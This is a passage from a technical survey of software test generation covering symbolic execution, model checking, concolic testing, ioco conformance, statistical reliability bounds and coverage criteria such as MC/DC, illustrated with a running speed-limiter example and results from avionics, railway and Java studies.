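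Stronger hypotheses allow smaller test sets. They range from assuming almost nothing, which requires the exhaustive set, to assuming that the program is correct, which requires no tests. Gaudel's group built a tool called LOFT to help people choose hypotheses between these extremes. LOFT splits the conditions in a specification into cases, for instance dividing "≤" into "<" and "=", and solves the resulting equations to find one input for each case.

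In a project with a French certification agency, the group applied LOFT to the onboard software of an automatic subway. For the module that controls the doors, 25 equations produced 254 tests. Of these, 230 concerned the emergency stop, and some of them tested combinations of conditions that the certifiers hadn't yet considered. For an equation that takes the lowest of four speed limits, the same strategy would have produced 25,920 tests, many of them comparing limits that had no effect on the result, so the group chose the cases by hand.

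A second experiment measured how often the hypotheses failed. Researchers in Toulouse had made 1,345 faulty copies, or mutants, of a small procedure from a nuclear shutdown system. LOFT generated five sets of 282 tests, which rejected 96.5% to 97.8% of the mutants. They did better than tests chosen to follow every path through the code, but 29 to 47 mutants passed each set. The hypotheses must have been false for any of those mutants that violated the specification.

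Even an exact specification doesn't always provide an oracle. A stack, for instance, is a list in which the last item added is the first removed. A program might store it as an array and a counter, and leave removed items in the array. Two stacks can then look different in memory although they hold the same items. Gaudel compares them only through sequences of operations that end in a simple value, such as a number, and treats them as equal if no such sequence distinguishes them. There are usually infinitely many of these sequences, so the oracle needs its own hypotheses.

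### Conformance testing with ioco

A communication protocol may respond to the same message in several acceptable ways, or send messages that nobody asked for. A tester therefore can't write down one expected response for each input. Jan Tretmans's *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence* (1996) is an early statement of the theory that testers now use for such systems. Its central definition, called ioco for "input-output conformance", says that an implementation i conforms to a specification s if

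for every sequence σ that s allows, out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ).

Here out(i after σ) is the set of outputs that i might produce next, after the sequence σ of inputs and outputs. Silence, which Tretmans calls quiescence, counts as an output. Suppose the specification allows a drinks machine to serve either tea or coffee after a coin is inserted. A machine that always serves coffee conforms. A machine that serves soup, or takes the coin and does nothing, doesn't conform. If the specification doesn't mention a button, the machine may do anything when someone presses it.

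The tester is a program that chooses whether to send an input, wait for an output or stop. It reports a failure when it observes an output that the specification doesn't allow. In practice, it needs a time limit to determine that the system is silent, so it may classify a slow system as silent. *Time for Quiescence* (2025) adds these time limits to the formal model. The test generators TGV and TorX are based on ioco. Rushby describes a related approach, used in the tool SpecExplorer, that treats testing as a game between the tester and the system.

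Conformance theory guarantees that a long enough series of tests will reveal any departure from the specification. Rushby considers this "mainly of theoretical interest", because testers can run relatively few tests and care more about finding bugs early in the series. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (Simao and Petrenko, 2014) showed that a finite suite can be enough, but only for restricted classes of specifications and implementations.

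### What failure-free hours establish

Statistical testing assumes that the tester draws inputs independently and with the same frequencies as in real use, but it assumes nothing about the program's structure. If a randomly drawn input causes a failure with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which drops below 5% when pn exceeds 3. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The same problem of estimating unseen failures arises in fuzzing and in measuring how often a language model produces a rare harmful output.

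Suppose a tester picks the limiter's speed and mode at random from all 32-bit integers. About one pair in 8.6 billion triggers the fault, so a billion tests would miss it with a probability of 89%. The tester would then correctly conclude that the failure probability is below 3 in a billion. But this bound applies to real use only to the extent that the test inputs resemble real inputs. If the vehicle always runs in mode 998, the limiter will fail whenever someone requests more than 120.

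In aircraft certification, supporting a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's figure of 114,000 years corresponds to one billion hours. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries, and changing the software would in principle require starting again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) also considered having several teams write separate versions of a program and using the majority output. If three versions failed independently, the combined system could be far more reliable than any one of them. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates would again take an impractical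 amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new evidence. If an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is 50%, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. A much stronger claim requires strong evidence from other sources beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered experience with similar products, redundant design and formal proof, and judged that none could justify the figures that aircraft makers needed.

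Later researchers asked how much tests can add when that other evidence is good but incomplete. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, start from the probability that a program has no faults at all. Suppose that proofs and a careful development process make an assessor 90% confident of this, and that the assessor knows nothing about the failure rate if the program does have faults. Let x be the chance that a faulty program would survive t hours. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

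(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

The worst case is x ≈ 0.49, which gives 97.4%, compared with 50% for the assessor who started with no such evidence. Over a future much longer than the test, the guaranteed figure falls back towards the original 90%, so nearly all the confidence over a whole fleet's lifetime comes from the prior evidence. But a new type of aircraft starts with only a few in service, so the hours it will fly in its first year may be comparable to those already flown in tests. Each year without a failure then supports a claim about the next.

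## Solvers that compute test inputs, from 1976

Random tests would probably miss the speed limiter's fault, but someone reading the code would notice the line about the mode and work out which value to try. In the 1970s, researchers automated this kind of reading by running programs on symbols instead of numbers and solving the resulting formulas.

### Symbolic execution

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) presented symbolic execution as a practical approach between testing a few inputs and proving a program correct for all of them. *SELECT*, an experimental system by Boyer, Elspas and Levitt, was a similar compromise between automated proof and ad hoc debugging. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the technique's original purpose as testing whether software can violate certain properties.

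Symbolic execution gives each input a symbol, here s for the speed and m for the mode, and follows the program line by line. A variable can hold a formula such as 3m + 7 as well as a number. The tool also keeps a path condition, the constraint that inputs must satisfy for the program to follow the current path. At the start, this condition is "true", because every input is still possible. At each "if", the tool checks whether the path condition already determines the outcome. If it does, the tool continues along the only possible branch. Otherwise it splits the run in two, adding the tested condition to one path condition and its negation to the other.

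The limiter contains two "if" statements, so its text has four paths:

| Mode check | Speed check | Path condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 3m + 7 = 3001 and s > MAX | infeasible |
| true | false | 3m + 7 = 3001 and s ≤ MAX | s |
| false | true | 3m + 7 ≠ 3001 and s > 120 | 120 |
| false | false | 3m + 7 ≠ 3001 and s ≤ 120 | s |

No input follows the first path, because no 32-bit integer is greater than MAX. If integers had unlimited size, as King's basic theory assumed, a speed of 2³¹ would follow that path. As with binary search, the answer depends on how the tool models the machine's arithmetic.

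To look for a violation, the tool adds the condition that the result exceeds 120 to each of the other three paths:

- 3m + 7 = 3001, s ≤ MAX and s > 120
- 3m + 7 ≠ 3001, s > 120 and 120 > 120
- 3m + 7 ≠ 3001, s ≤ 120 and s > 120

The second and third are contradictions. The first forces m to be 998, even with wraparound, and allows any speed of 121 or more. A solver can therefore return mode = 998 and speed = 121, which is a failing test.

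If an engineer deletes the line that sets the cap to MAX, the cap stays at 120 in every mode. All four paths are then feasible, but each returns either 120 or a speed of at most 120. Adding "the result exceeds 120" to any path's conditions gives a contradiction, so the property holds for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs.

King showed why this counts as a proof. Two different paths have incompatible path conditions, and every input follows some path, so the paths divide up all possible inputs. If there are finitely many paths, checking the requirement on each of them proves the program correct. He ran a binary search on an array of five symbolic values and got eleven paths, which together cover every possible array of five integers. In five of them the program finds the number it is searching for, once at each position, and in the other six the number is missing.

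Loops often make the number of paths infinite. King's example computes xʸ by repeated multiplication. One path returns 1 when y is less than 1, another returns x when y = 1, another x² when y = 2, and so on. To prove such a program correct, an engineer must supply a fact that holds at the start of every round of the loop. In this example, the fact is that the result so far equals x raised to the number of completed rounds. Symbolically executing one round, starting from any values that satisfy this fact, then shows that the fact still holds afterwards. Robert Floyd had developed this style of proof in the 1960s.

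King's system, EFFIGY, handled only integers and arrays of integers. At each split, the user could choose which branch to follow, or the system could explore all of them up to a chosen number of steps. King wrote that its practical use was "still quite limited". The method needs an answer from a theorem prover at almost every branch, and fast SAT and SMT solvers became available only decades later.

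### Model checkers as test generators

A model checker explores every state a finite-state machine can reach and checks whether a property holds throughout. If the machine can violate a safety property, the model checker returns a run that does so, called a counterexample. Engineers first used model checkers to verify hardware designs, but the same tools can produce tests. To generate a test that reaches some target, the tester has the model checker check the claim that the machine never reaches it. If the claim is false, the counterexample is a route to the target. Rushby considers this discovery a major impetus for practical test generation, since testers could use existing model checkers unchanged.

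For the turnstile in the previous section, a tester can claim that it never responds "free". The model checker returns a counterexample in which a coin is followed by a push. This run also contains the correct responses, which serve as the test's oracle. If the target is unreachable, the model checker proves the claim and the tester can stop looking for a test, as a chip tester can for a redundant fault.

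*Using Model Checking to Generate Tests from Requirements Specifications* (Gargantini and Heitmeyer, 1999) applied this method to requirements written as tables, generating tests to cover each branch of the specification. *Using Model Checking to Generate Tests from Specifications* (Ammann, Black and Majurski, 1998) chose its targets by making small changes, or mutations, to the specification of a car's cruise control. A table lists when the cruise control switches between its four modes. For example, it switches from cruise mode to "override" if the driver brakes.

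The team wrote each row of the table twice, once as part of the machine and once as a property the machine should satisfy. Changing the property to "braking in cruise mode does not lead to override" makes it false. The model checker then returns a run that reaches cruise mode, brakes and ends in override, which is a test a correct program should pass. Changing the machine instead of the property gives a run with wrong behaviour, which a correct program should not reproduce.

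Some mutations do not change what a program or model does. No algorithm can find all of these in ordinary programs, so people usually have to identify them by hand. For a finite-state machine, the model checker proves that such a mutation is harmless by finding no counterexample.

The 275 mutants produced 60 tests that a correct program should fail and 11 that it should pass. Together, the tests executed 14 of the 16 branches in a Java version of the cruise control. One of the remaining two branches was infeasible. The other required a step in which the mode stayed the same, but the table listed only mode changes, so there was no row to mutate. The study measured coverage on a single program of under 100 lines, so it shows that the method is feasible but gives little evidence of how many faults it would find.

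### Simplifying for proof and simplifying for tests

Many specifications have too many states for a model checker, or infinitely many, so engineers simplify them first. Proof and test generation need opposite kinds of simplification. As Rushby explains, a simplified model used for proof should include every behaviour of the real system and may include extra ones. If the model contains no violation, neither does the real system. For test generation, every behaviour in the model should be possible in the real system, but the model may omit some real behaviours.

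*Abstracting Formal Specifications to Generate Software Tests via Model Checking* (Ammann and Black, 1999) illustrates the second kind with a bank account. Customers deposit or withdraw one florin at a time, and the balance can grow without limit. The simplified model keeps balances of 0, 1 and 2 and merges all others into one state, "other". Once a run enters "other", the model marks the run as unreliable, and later violations in that run don't count. Ammann and Black proved that every counterexample from the simplified model is a real run of the original. But the model would yield no counterexample to the false claim that the balance never reaches 3.

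An engineer who wanted a proof would keep the runs that pass through "other" and let a withdrawal there lead either to 2 or back to "other". The model would then include some impossible runs, such as depositing three florins and successfully withdrawing four. A property that holds in this model also holds for the real account, but a counterexample might be one of the impossible runs, so someone would have to check it.

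### Bounded model checking

In 1999, Armin Biere and colleagues introduced a method that searches all runs up to a fixed length with a SAT solver. Let I(s) mean that s is a possible starting state, T(s, s′) that the system can move from s to s′ in one step, and P(s) that s satisfies the property. A violation within k steps is a solution of

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ)).

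The first part describes a run of k steps, and the bracket at the end requires at least one of its states to violate the property. For example, this controller changes a vehicle's speed in response to a button:

```
speed = 0
repeat forever:
    read button
    if button == UP and speed < 130:
        speed = speed + 1
    if button == DOWN and speed > 0:
        speed = speed - 1
```

The speed should never exceed 120, but the programmer typed 130. The shortest failing run has 121 presses of UP. The formula has no solution with k = 120, so a search that stopped at 120 rounds would have missed the fault. With k = 121, the solver finds the failing run.

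Induction can prove a property for runs of any length. Suppose the programmer corrects 130 to 120. The speed starts at 0, which satisfies the property. The solver then looks for any speed of at most 120 that one round could raise above 120. It finds none, because the program adds 1 only to speeds below 120. The property therefore holds after every round.

This second query can fail even when the property is true. If both buttons changed the speed by 2 instead of 1, the speed would always be even, so it could never be 7. But the solver would find that a speed of 5 satisfies "the speed is not 7" and that one round can turn 5 into 7. Nothing in the query rules out 5, although the controller never reaches it. The engineer can fix this by proving a stronger property, that the speed is always even. Another method, k-induction, assumes instead that the property held for the last k rounds, which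 is enough in some cases.

CBMC, a tool that Edmund Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda introduced in 2004, applies bounded model checking to programs in C. It works in three stages:

1. **Unroll.** CBMC replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, each inside an "if" that checks whether the loop would still be running.
2. **Encode.** It gives every assignment a new variable. In the limiter, the first cap becomes cap₁ = 120, and the second becomes cap₂, which equals MAX if 3m + 7 = 3001 and cap₁ otherwise. It then turns each operation on 32-bit integers into clauses about individual bits, much as Larrabee did for logic gates.
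3. **Solve.** It adds the negated property and runs a solver on the result.

One formula covers all the limiter's paths, whereas symbolic execution uses a separate formula for each. CBMC can also add a check, after the last copy of each loop's body, that the loop has finished. If the solver proves that this check always succeeds, the bound was high enough and the result covers every run. Otherwise, some runs are longer than the bound and remain unexamined.

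A bounded model checker can also use an SMT solver, which allows variables with infinitely many possible values. Rushby's example is real-valued inputs that represent delays, which testers can use to test programs that must respond in time.

### Concolic testing

Symbolic execution fails when a program calls code that the tool can't turn into a formula. DART, which Patrice Godefroid, Nils Klarlund and Koushik Sen introduced in 2005, avoids much of this problem by running the program on real inputs while tracking the symbolic formulas. CUTE, published the same year, extended the idea to data structures linked by pointers and named the method "concolic" testing, from "concrete" and "symbolic".

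Suppose that the limiter ends with a check that the result is at most 120, and that the first random input is speed 57 and mode 12. The tool proceeds as follows:

1. The input (57, 12) passes. The tool records the path condition 3m + 7 ≠ 3001 and s ≤ 120.
2. It reverses the second part and solves 3m + 7 ≠ 3001 and s > 120. The solution (121, 12) returns 120 and passes.
3. It goes back and reverses the first part, which gives mode 998. The input (57, 998) returns 57 and passes. On this path, the final check adds the condition s ≤ 120.
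4. It reverses that condition and gets (121, 998). The limiter returns 121 and the check fails.

The first three tests cover every feasible path through the limiter, so the tool finds the fault only because it treats the final check as another branch to explore. King had noted that an assertion is shorthand for an "if" statement that raises an error.

Values from real runs help when the solver has no formula for part of the program. For example, a program might check whether speed = checksum(mode), where checksum is a library function whose source code is unavailable. The tool runs the program with mode 12 and records that checksum returns, say, 40,961. It then keeps mode at 12 and sets speed to 40,961, which satisfies the check. A purely symbolic tool would need a formula for checksum.

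This doesn't work for every check. If the program compares checksum(mode) with 3001, the tool has to find a mode that produces this value, and nobody knows a practical way to do that if the function is a secure cryptographic hash. Fixing the mode at 12 also excludes all other modes from the query, so if the solver finds no solution, the path may still be feasible with another mode. Concolic testing that relies on such shortcuts can find faults but can't prove there are none.

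### KLEE and SAGE

KLEE is a symbolic execution tool for programs compiled from C and similar languages. It copies the program's state wherever a path splits and continues both copies, whereas DART reruns the program from the start for each new path. Copying the state avoids repeated work but uses more memory.

In 2008, Cristian Cadar, Daniel Dunbar and Dawson Engler ran KLEE for about an hour on each of the 89 stand-alone programs in the GNU core utilities, the small, heavily used commands for handling files and text on Linux. Its tests executed more than 90% of each program's lines on average. Over the whole collection, they covered 16.8 percentage points more than the test suite the developers had built over 15 years. KLEE also found ten crashes, three of them caused by bugs present since at least 1992.

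Crashes are a weak oracle, so the team also ran KLEE on pairs of programs meant to do the same thing, one from the core utilities and one from Busybox, a smaller collection. They gave both programs the same symbolic input and checked that the outputs matched, which is the software equivalent of connecting the outputs of two circuits to an XOR gate. This revealed incorrect results that didn't cause a crash.

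Programs also interact with files, networks and the operating system. KLEE replaces about 40 Linux system calls with simplified versions, written in roughly 2,500 lines of code. These versions can return errors that are hard to produce in ordinary testing, such as a full disk, but they may not behave exactly like the real system. A later tool, S2E, runs the entire operating system in a virtual machine and symbolically executes only the part the tester cares about. Researchers used it to find memory errors and other bugs in Windows device drivers that had been on sale for years.

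Microsoft's SAGE brought concolic testing to much larger programs. It works on machine code and looks for security flaws in programs that read files, such as documents and images. One symbolic run of Excel on a 45,000-byte file executes nearly a billion instructions, so generating one test per run would be far too slow. SAGE runs the program on a valid file, records the path condition and negates its constraints one at a time, keeping the constraints before each one. One run can generate thousands of new files this way.

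SAGE found about a third of the bugs that Microsoft discovered by fuzzing file formats during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran it last, so the other tools had already missed those bugs. This is good evidence that SAGE reaches code that random changes to files don't, but it doesn't show how many of the same bugs the other tools would have found with the extra computing time. SAGE also relied on a weak oracle, which detected only crashes and similar errors.

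### Railway signalling

Safety-critical software is in some ways easier to analyse than a word processor. In *Automatically Generating Test Cases for Safety-Critical Software via Symbolic Execution*, Kurian, Briola and colleagues (2022) studied 37 programs from a signalling unit for Italian high-speed trains. Engineers wrote them in Scade, a language for safety-critical systems that limits in advance the number of times each loop can run and forbids recursion. Scade's compiler turns each program into C code that doesn't request extra memory while running. As a result, the C code for each step has a finite number of paths.

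The researchers built a tool around KLEE that runs each program for several steps, stopping when the program returns to an earlier state. The tool finished within 31 minutes for every program and within a minute for most. Its tests covered at least 90% of the targets in 23 programs and between 72% and 89% in the others. In the slower programs that the team examined, no solver query took more than a millisecond. These programs were slow because of their large input data structures, not because the arithmetic was hard.

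Engineers had written tests by hand for three of the programs. For one, which controls how a train moves while railway staff assemble it, they had spent 16 hours and reached 95% coverage. The tool took 286 seconds and reached 86%. Its tests missed what the program does after waiting several steps for a message that never arrives, because the program stays in the same state while it waits. For the other two programs, the tool's tests had slightly higher coverage than the manual ones.

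The tool generates inputs but can't check whether the outputs are right. Test engineers therefore compared the inputs with the written requirements and added the expected results, which took a few minutes per test. The completed tests revealed seven previously unknown faults in four programs. One program updated an array from its second item instead of its first. These faults are stronger evidence than the coverage figures, although the study doesn't show how many faults the tests missed.

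In *Automated Test Case Generation for Safety-Critical Software in Scade*, Kurian, Braione and colleagues compared three methods on the same 37 programs: symbolic execution with KLEE, bounded model checking with CBMC, and fuzzing with AFL. They allowed up to five hours per program and measured a strict form of coverage used in certification. Because AFL makes random choices, they kept the best of three attempts.

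| Tool | Programs with the highest coverage, including ties | Programs with the highest coverage outright |
|---|---|---|
| KLEE | 26 | 11 |
| CBMC | 24 | 10 |
| AFL | 8 | 1 |

AFL did badly where a branch required one particular value or one of a few values, such as the limiter's mode 998. CBMC ran out of memory on six programs, on a machine with 150 gigabytes, until the researchers limited each loop to 1,000 rounds. This limit was the main reason CBMC covered only 46% of a program that monitors level crossings, compared with KLEE's 85%. KLEE used all five hours on the program that had taken 286 seconds in the first study, perhaps because the researchers had changed how KLEE runs successive steps.

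Combining the tests from all three tools gave at least 90% coverage for 31 of the 37 programs. All the programs come from a single project and are written in a language that suits these methods, so the results may not carry over to ordinary C code.

### Jet engines

An aircraft supplier has to show that its tests come from the requirements and not from the code, because tests based on the code could repeat a programmer's misunderstanding. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, by Sun, Brain and colleagues, describes work with Rolls-Royce on generating such tests with CBMC. The engineers first wrote each requirement as a contract, which states what must be true before a procedure runs and what must be true afterwards. CBMC then generated tests from the contract alone.

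The tool targets the boundaries in each condition, where programmers often make mistakes. For example, for "M ≥ 0 and N ≤ 1000", it considers M below, at and above 0, and N below, at and above 1000. It skips the combination in which both parts are false, leaving eight. For each one, it adds the claim that the combination never occurs, and the counterexample to that claim supplies the test inputs.

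For the limiter, this approach would generate speeds below, at and above 120. The requirement doesn't mention particular modes, so the solver could choose any mode and would almost certainly not choose 998. All the tests would pass. Aviation guidance therefore has a second step, in which engineers measure how much of the code the tests executed. They would find that no test reached the line that sets the cap to MAX, and would have to explain why the program contains a line no requirement calls for.

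The researchers tried the tool on parts of a health-monitoring component and a temperature sensor component. The generated tests executed every statement in ten of the eleven procedures and 69% of the statements in the other. They don't report any faults found or compare the tests with manual ones. The company was interested because writing and reviewing tests takes so long. Sun and colleagues estimate two days per procedure, so a program with 10,000 procedures would need 20,000 days. They put this at 50 person-years, although at 220 working days a year it would be about 90.

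The engineers still had to write the contracts. *Requirements-Based Test Generation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 267 papers, notes that people often write requirements in ordinary language, which may be too ambiguous for automated test generation. Someone has to resolve those ambiguities before a solver can help, and a mistake at that stage produces tests for the wrong requirement.

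### Too many paths and unsolvable conditions

A program with n independent "if" statements in a row has 2ⁿ paths, so thirty of them give more than a billion. The Firefox browser contains over 500,000 "if" statements, and if only one in a thousand could take either branch, it would have about 2⁵⁰⁰ paths. No tool can examine them all, so on large programs symbolic execution can choose tests but cannot serve as a proof.

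Tools can first explore the paths that seem most likely to reach new code. KLEE, for instance, favours paths close to unexecuted lines and avoids those that keep repeating the same loop. This spreads the tests across more of the code but doesn't reduce the number of paths.

Merging paths reduces their number. After the limiter's first "if", a tool could continue with a single run in which the cap is "MAX if 3m + 7 = 3001, and 120 otherwise". For thirty such statements in a row, this replaces a billion runs with one, but the solver then has to handle all the combinations inside one formula, which sometimes makes the search slower overall. One remedy is to estimate the extra solving time beforehand and merge only where the saving is likely to be greater. In experiments, this made symbolic execution several orders of magnitude faster.

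Some conditions are difficult to solve even on a single path. King already struggled with array positions that depend on the input. If a program reads A(i) and i is a symbol, the result could be any item in the array. The tool can treat each position as a separate case, which multiplies the paths, or store one formula that covers all positions, which makes every later query harder. Multiplication of two unknowns, floating-point arithmetic and text processing cause similar trouble.

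Since 2025, researchers have tried using language models for conditions that solvers handle badly. Cottontail, for example, tests programs that read structured text such as XML or SQL. A solver may satisfy a path condition with text that isn't valid XML, which the program then rejects before reaching the code the tester wants to examine. Cottontail uses a language model to satisfy the condition and complete the rest of the input in a valid format. AutoBug replaces the solver with a language model. It splits a program into paths and gives the model each path as a shorter piece of code, so the code doesn't have to be translated into logic.

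A tester can check an input from a language model by running the program on it, so a wrong input wastes only a little time. But if the model's answer is that no input can reach a line, the tester has no input to run. A SAT solver can give the same answer with a proof that a separate program can check, so a tool meant to prove a property still needs a solver or some other source of checkable proofs.

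## Coverage targets and random testing, from 1990

A solver can find an input for almost any target in a small program, but someone has to choose the targets. They usually come from the program's structure, such as every line or every branch, and a test suite's coverage is the share of them it exercises. Testers also use coverage to decide when to stop. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey, gives the example of stopping once the tests have executed every statement.

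### From lines to MC/DC

Executing every statement is a weak requirement. If an "if" has no "else", one test in which its condition is true executes all the statements, and nobody finds out what happens when it is false. Branch coverage requires each "if" to go both ways, but this still leaves a lot untested when a program combines several conditions. Suppose an aircraft should allow reverse thrust only if

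A AND (B OR C),

where A means that the pilot has selected it, B that the left wheels carry weight and C that the right wheels do. Engineers call the whole expression a decision and its three parts conditions. One test with everything true and one with everything false give full branch coverage. Both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten about the wheels and written only A.

Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, which is manageable, but twenty have more than a million. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a compromise. Each condition has to change the outcome at least once while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

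| Test | A | B | C | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | allowed |
| 2 | false | true | false | blocked |
| 3 | true | false | false | blocked |
| 4 | true | false | true | allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. With 20 independent conditions, as few as 21 tests can be enough.

These four tests miss at least one plausible mistake. If the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes (A AND B) OR C, the program still gives the right answer on all four. But it allows reverse thrust whenever the right wheels carry weight, even if the pilot hasn't selected it. A tester could also have shown the effect of A by pairing test 4 with "false, false, true", which exposes the mistake. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, MC/DC is not a reliable criterion, because the faulty program passes one set of tests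 that satisfies MC/DC and fails another.

The aviation standard DO-178B, from 1992, requires MC/DC for the most critical software, whose failure could cause a crash. Less critical software needs only branch or statement coverage. DO-178C, which succeeded DO-178B, keeps the MC/DC requirement but lets developers use formal proof in place of some tests.

As in the jet-engine example, engineers measure coverage only after writing their tests from the requirements. According to *Requirements-Based Testing in a Model-Based World* (Heimdahl, Whalen and Miller, 2005), if the tests leave some code unexecuted, engineers can write more tests, add a missing requirement, establish that the code is deliberately switched off in this configuration, or delete it as dead code.

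The speed limiter has already passed three tests that cover all its feasible paths. Two of them, speed 100 in mode 998 and speed 200 in mode 0, are enough for full branch coverage. Each of the limiter's decisions has a single condition, so these two tests also satisfy MC/DC, but neither reveals the fault.

Pezzè and Young (2007) compare coverage criteria to building codes. Few people would buy a house just because it meets code, but many would refuse one that doesn't. Similarly, low coverage is a good reason to distrust a test suite, but it is harder to judge how much to trust one with high coverage.

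### Short tests that find little

Once tools could generate tests automatically, engineers could give them a coverage requirement as a goal. Heimdahl, George and Weber (2004), in *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*, tried this on a nearly production-ready model of a flight guidance system from the avionics company Rockwell Collins. They tested the part that determines the autopilot's guidance mode. They made 100 faulty versions of the model, with errors such as a negated condition or a wrong variable, and used a model checker to generate tests for three coverage criteria. They compared these tests with random tests given the same total time.

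The random tests revealed 66 of the faults. Tests that put every variable into each of its possible states revealed 32, tests that covered every transition revealed 58, and tests that made every decision both true and false revealed 56.

The researchers first suspected a bug in their tool, but the tests did achieve the intended coverage. The tests were too short, averaging only slightly more than one step. An aircraft carries two of these guidance systems, and the inactive one copies its state from the active one. The model checker looks for the shortest route to each target, which was usually to make the system inactive and have it copy the desired state from the other side. This covered the target without using the complicated rules that contained the faults. When the researchers forced the system to stay active, the tests for states found 46 faults instead of 32, but the tests for transitions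 found only one more, 59 instead of 58.

The second problem was masking. Suppose the reverse-thrust program first computes w = B OR C and later checks A AND w. Two tests with A false can make w true once and false once, which covers the decision B OR C. But reverse thrust stays blocked both times, so an error in w would have no visible effect. If the program skips the calculation of w whenever A is false, the tests may never run the code they are counted as covering.

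The often-repeated summary of this work, that coverage-directed tests do worse than random ones, is too broad. Heimdahl, Whalen and colleagues (2006), in *Testing Strategies for Model-Based Development*, returned to the flight guidance model, dropped the faults that made no difference to its behaviour, and added stronger criteria:

| Tests aimed at | Number of tests | Faults found, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
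| Nothing (random) | 100 | 66 |
| Every state | 115 | 32 |
| Every transition | 313 | 64 |
| Every decision | 435 | 67 |
| Every decision, actually evaluated | 478 | 69 |
| MC/DC | 537 | 70 |
| MC/DC, actually evaluated | 334 | 72 |

The accompanying text says that the coverage-directed tests performed consistently worse, but in this table only the tests for the two weakest criteria did, and those for the strongest criterion found everything.

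The same experiment measured the effect of discarding tests that add no coverage. The suite for the strongest criterion shrank from 334 tests to about 32, and the number of faults it found fell from 72 to an average of 66.8, even though its coverage stayed the same. Some of the discarded tests were evidently finding faults by running the same code under different conditions.

### Seven systems, with mixed results

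A single model with an unusual back door is weak evidence. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) extended the comparison to seven systems: four from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They planted up to 250 faults in each system and compared coverage-directed suites with random suites of the same size.

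On the four avionics systems, tests generated for the usual criteria, including MC/DC, mostly found fewer faults than random tests when the oracle checked only the outputs. On the other three systems, the criteria-based tests often did much better. The docking program does most of its work only after a particular sequence of events. Random tests of up to ten steps almost never produced that sequence, and they found 2% of the program's faults. The avionics systems can move between most of their states in a step or two, so random tests reach nearly everything.

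The pump also contained real faults made by its developers, and how many tests exposed them depended heavily on the oracle. In the part that manages prescriptions, 46% of the MC/DC tests and 34% of the random tests failed when the oracle checked every internal variable. When it checked only the outputs, 1.8% of the MC/DC tests and 27% of the random tests failed. The MC/DC tests triggered the faults but usually ended before the effects reached an output. The random tests ran for longer, which gave the errors time to reach an output.

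One remedy is observable MC/DC, which requires each condition to change its decision and the effect to reach something the oracle checks. The D-algorithm uses the same idea when it propagates a fault to an output pin. When the oracle checked only outputs, tests for this criterion found more planted faults than the same number of random tests in all seven systems. The results ranged from 95.3% against 90.1% for random tests in one flight guidance component to 58.3% against 15.4% in the pump's alarms. However, generating the tests takes a lot of computation, and the tool reached only about half the targets in the docking program. Random tests again did better on the real faults in the pump's alarms.

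Many of the real faults were also omissions, where the developers had forgotten a feature or the specification left a case open. Code coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run, so it cannot show that code is missing.

Another remedy is to use coverage only to select tests, not to generate them. Gay and colleagues generated 1,000 random tests and kept a subset that preserved their coverage. In the avionics systems, these subsets found up to 13% more faults than random subsets of the same size. Rushby explains that the two uses can give such different results because coverage was designed to measure the thoroughness of tests that people had written for some other reason. People rarely look for the easiest way to execute a line, but a model checker does. He suggests having it build long tours that pass through many targets, or giving it a description of a good test, such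 as one in which a driver moves the gear lever only one position at a time.

In experiments on railway software at Bombardier Transportation, a model-checking tool took about 90% less time than professional engineers to produce tests with the same branch coverage, but its tests didn't detect more planted faults. The engineers' tests caught more faults of certain kinds, including wrong logical operators and altered timers. In a classroom version with 23 master's students, tests they wrote from the requirements found significantly more faults than tests aimed at covering the code. These results come from one company and one university, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

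### Does higher coverage mean a better suite?

Most software is developed without a model checker, and its developers want to know whether a test suite with 80% coverage is better than one with 60%. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied this question in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developer-written tests of five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, and measured each suite's effectiveness by counting how many small artificial faults it detected.

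Suites with higher coverage detected more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage and fault detection were much less correlated. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which reads Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may therefore raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

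That last inference goes beyond their data. The programs were ordinary Java software, the strictest criterion measured was only related to MC/DC, and few of the test suites came near the full coverage that DO-178B requires. Several earlier studies had found that the benefits of coverage appear mainly when it is nearly complete.

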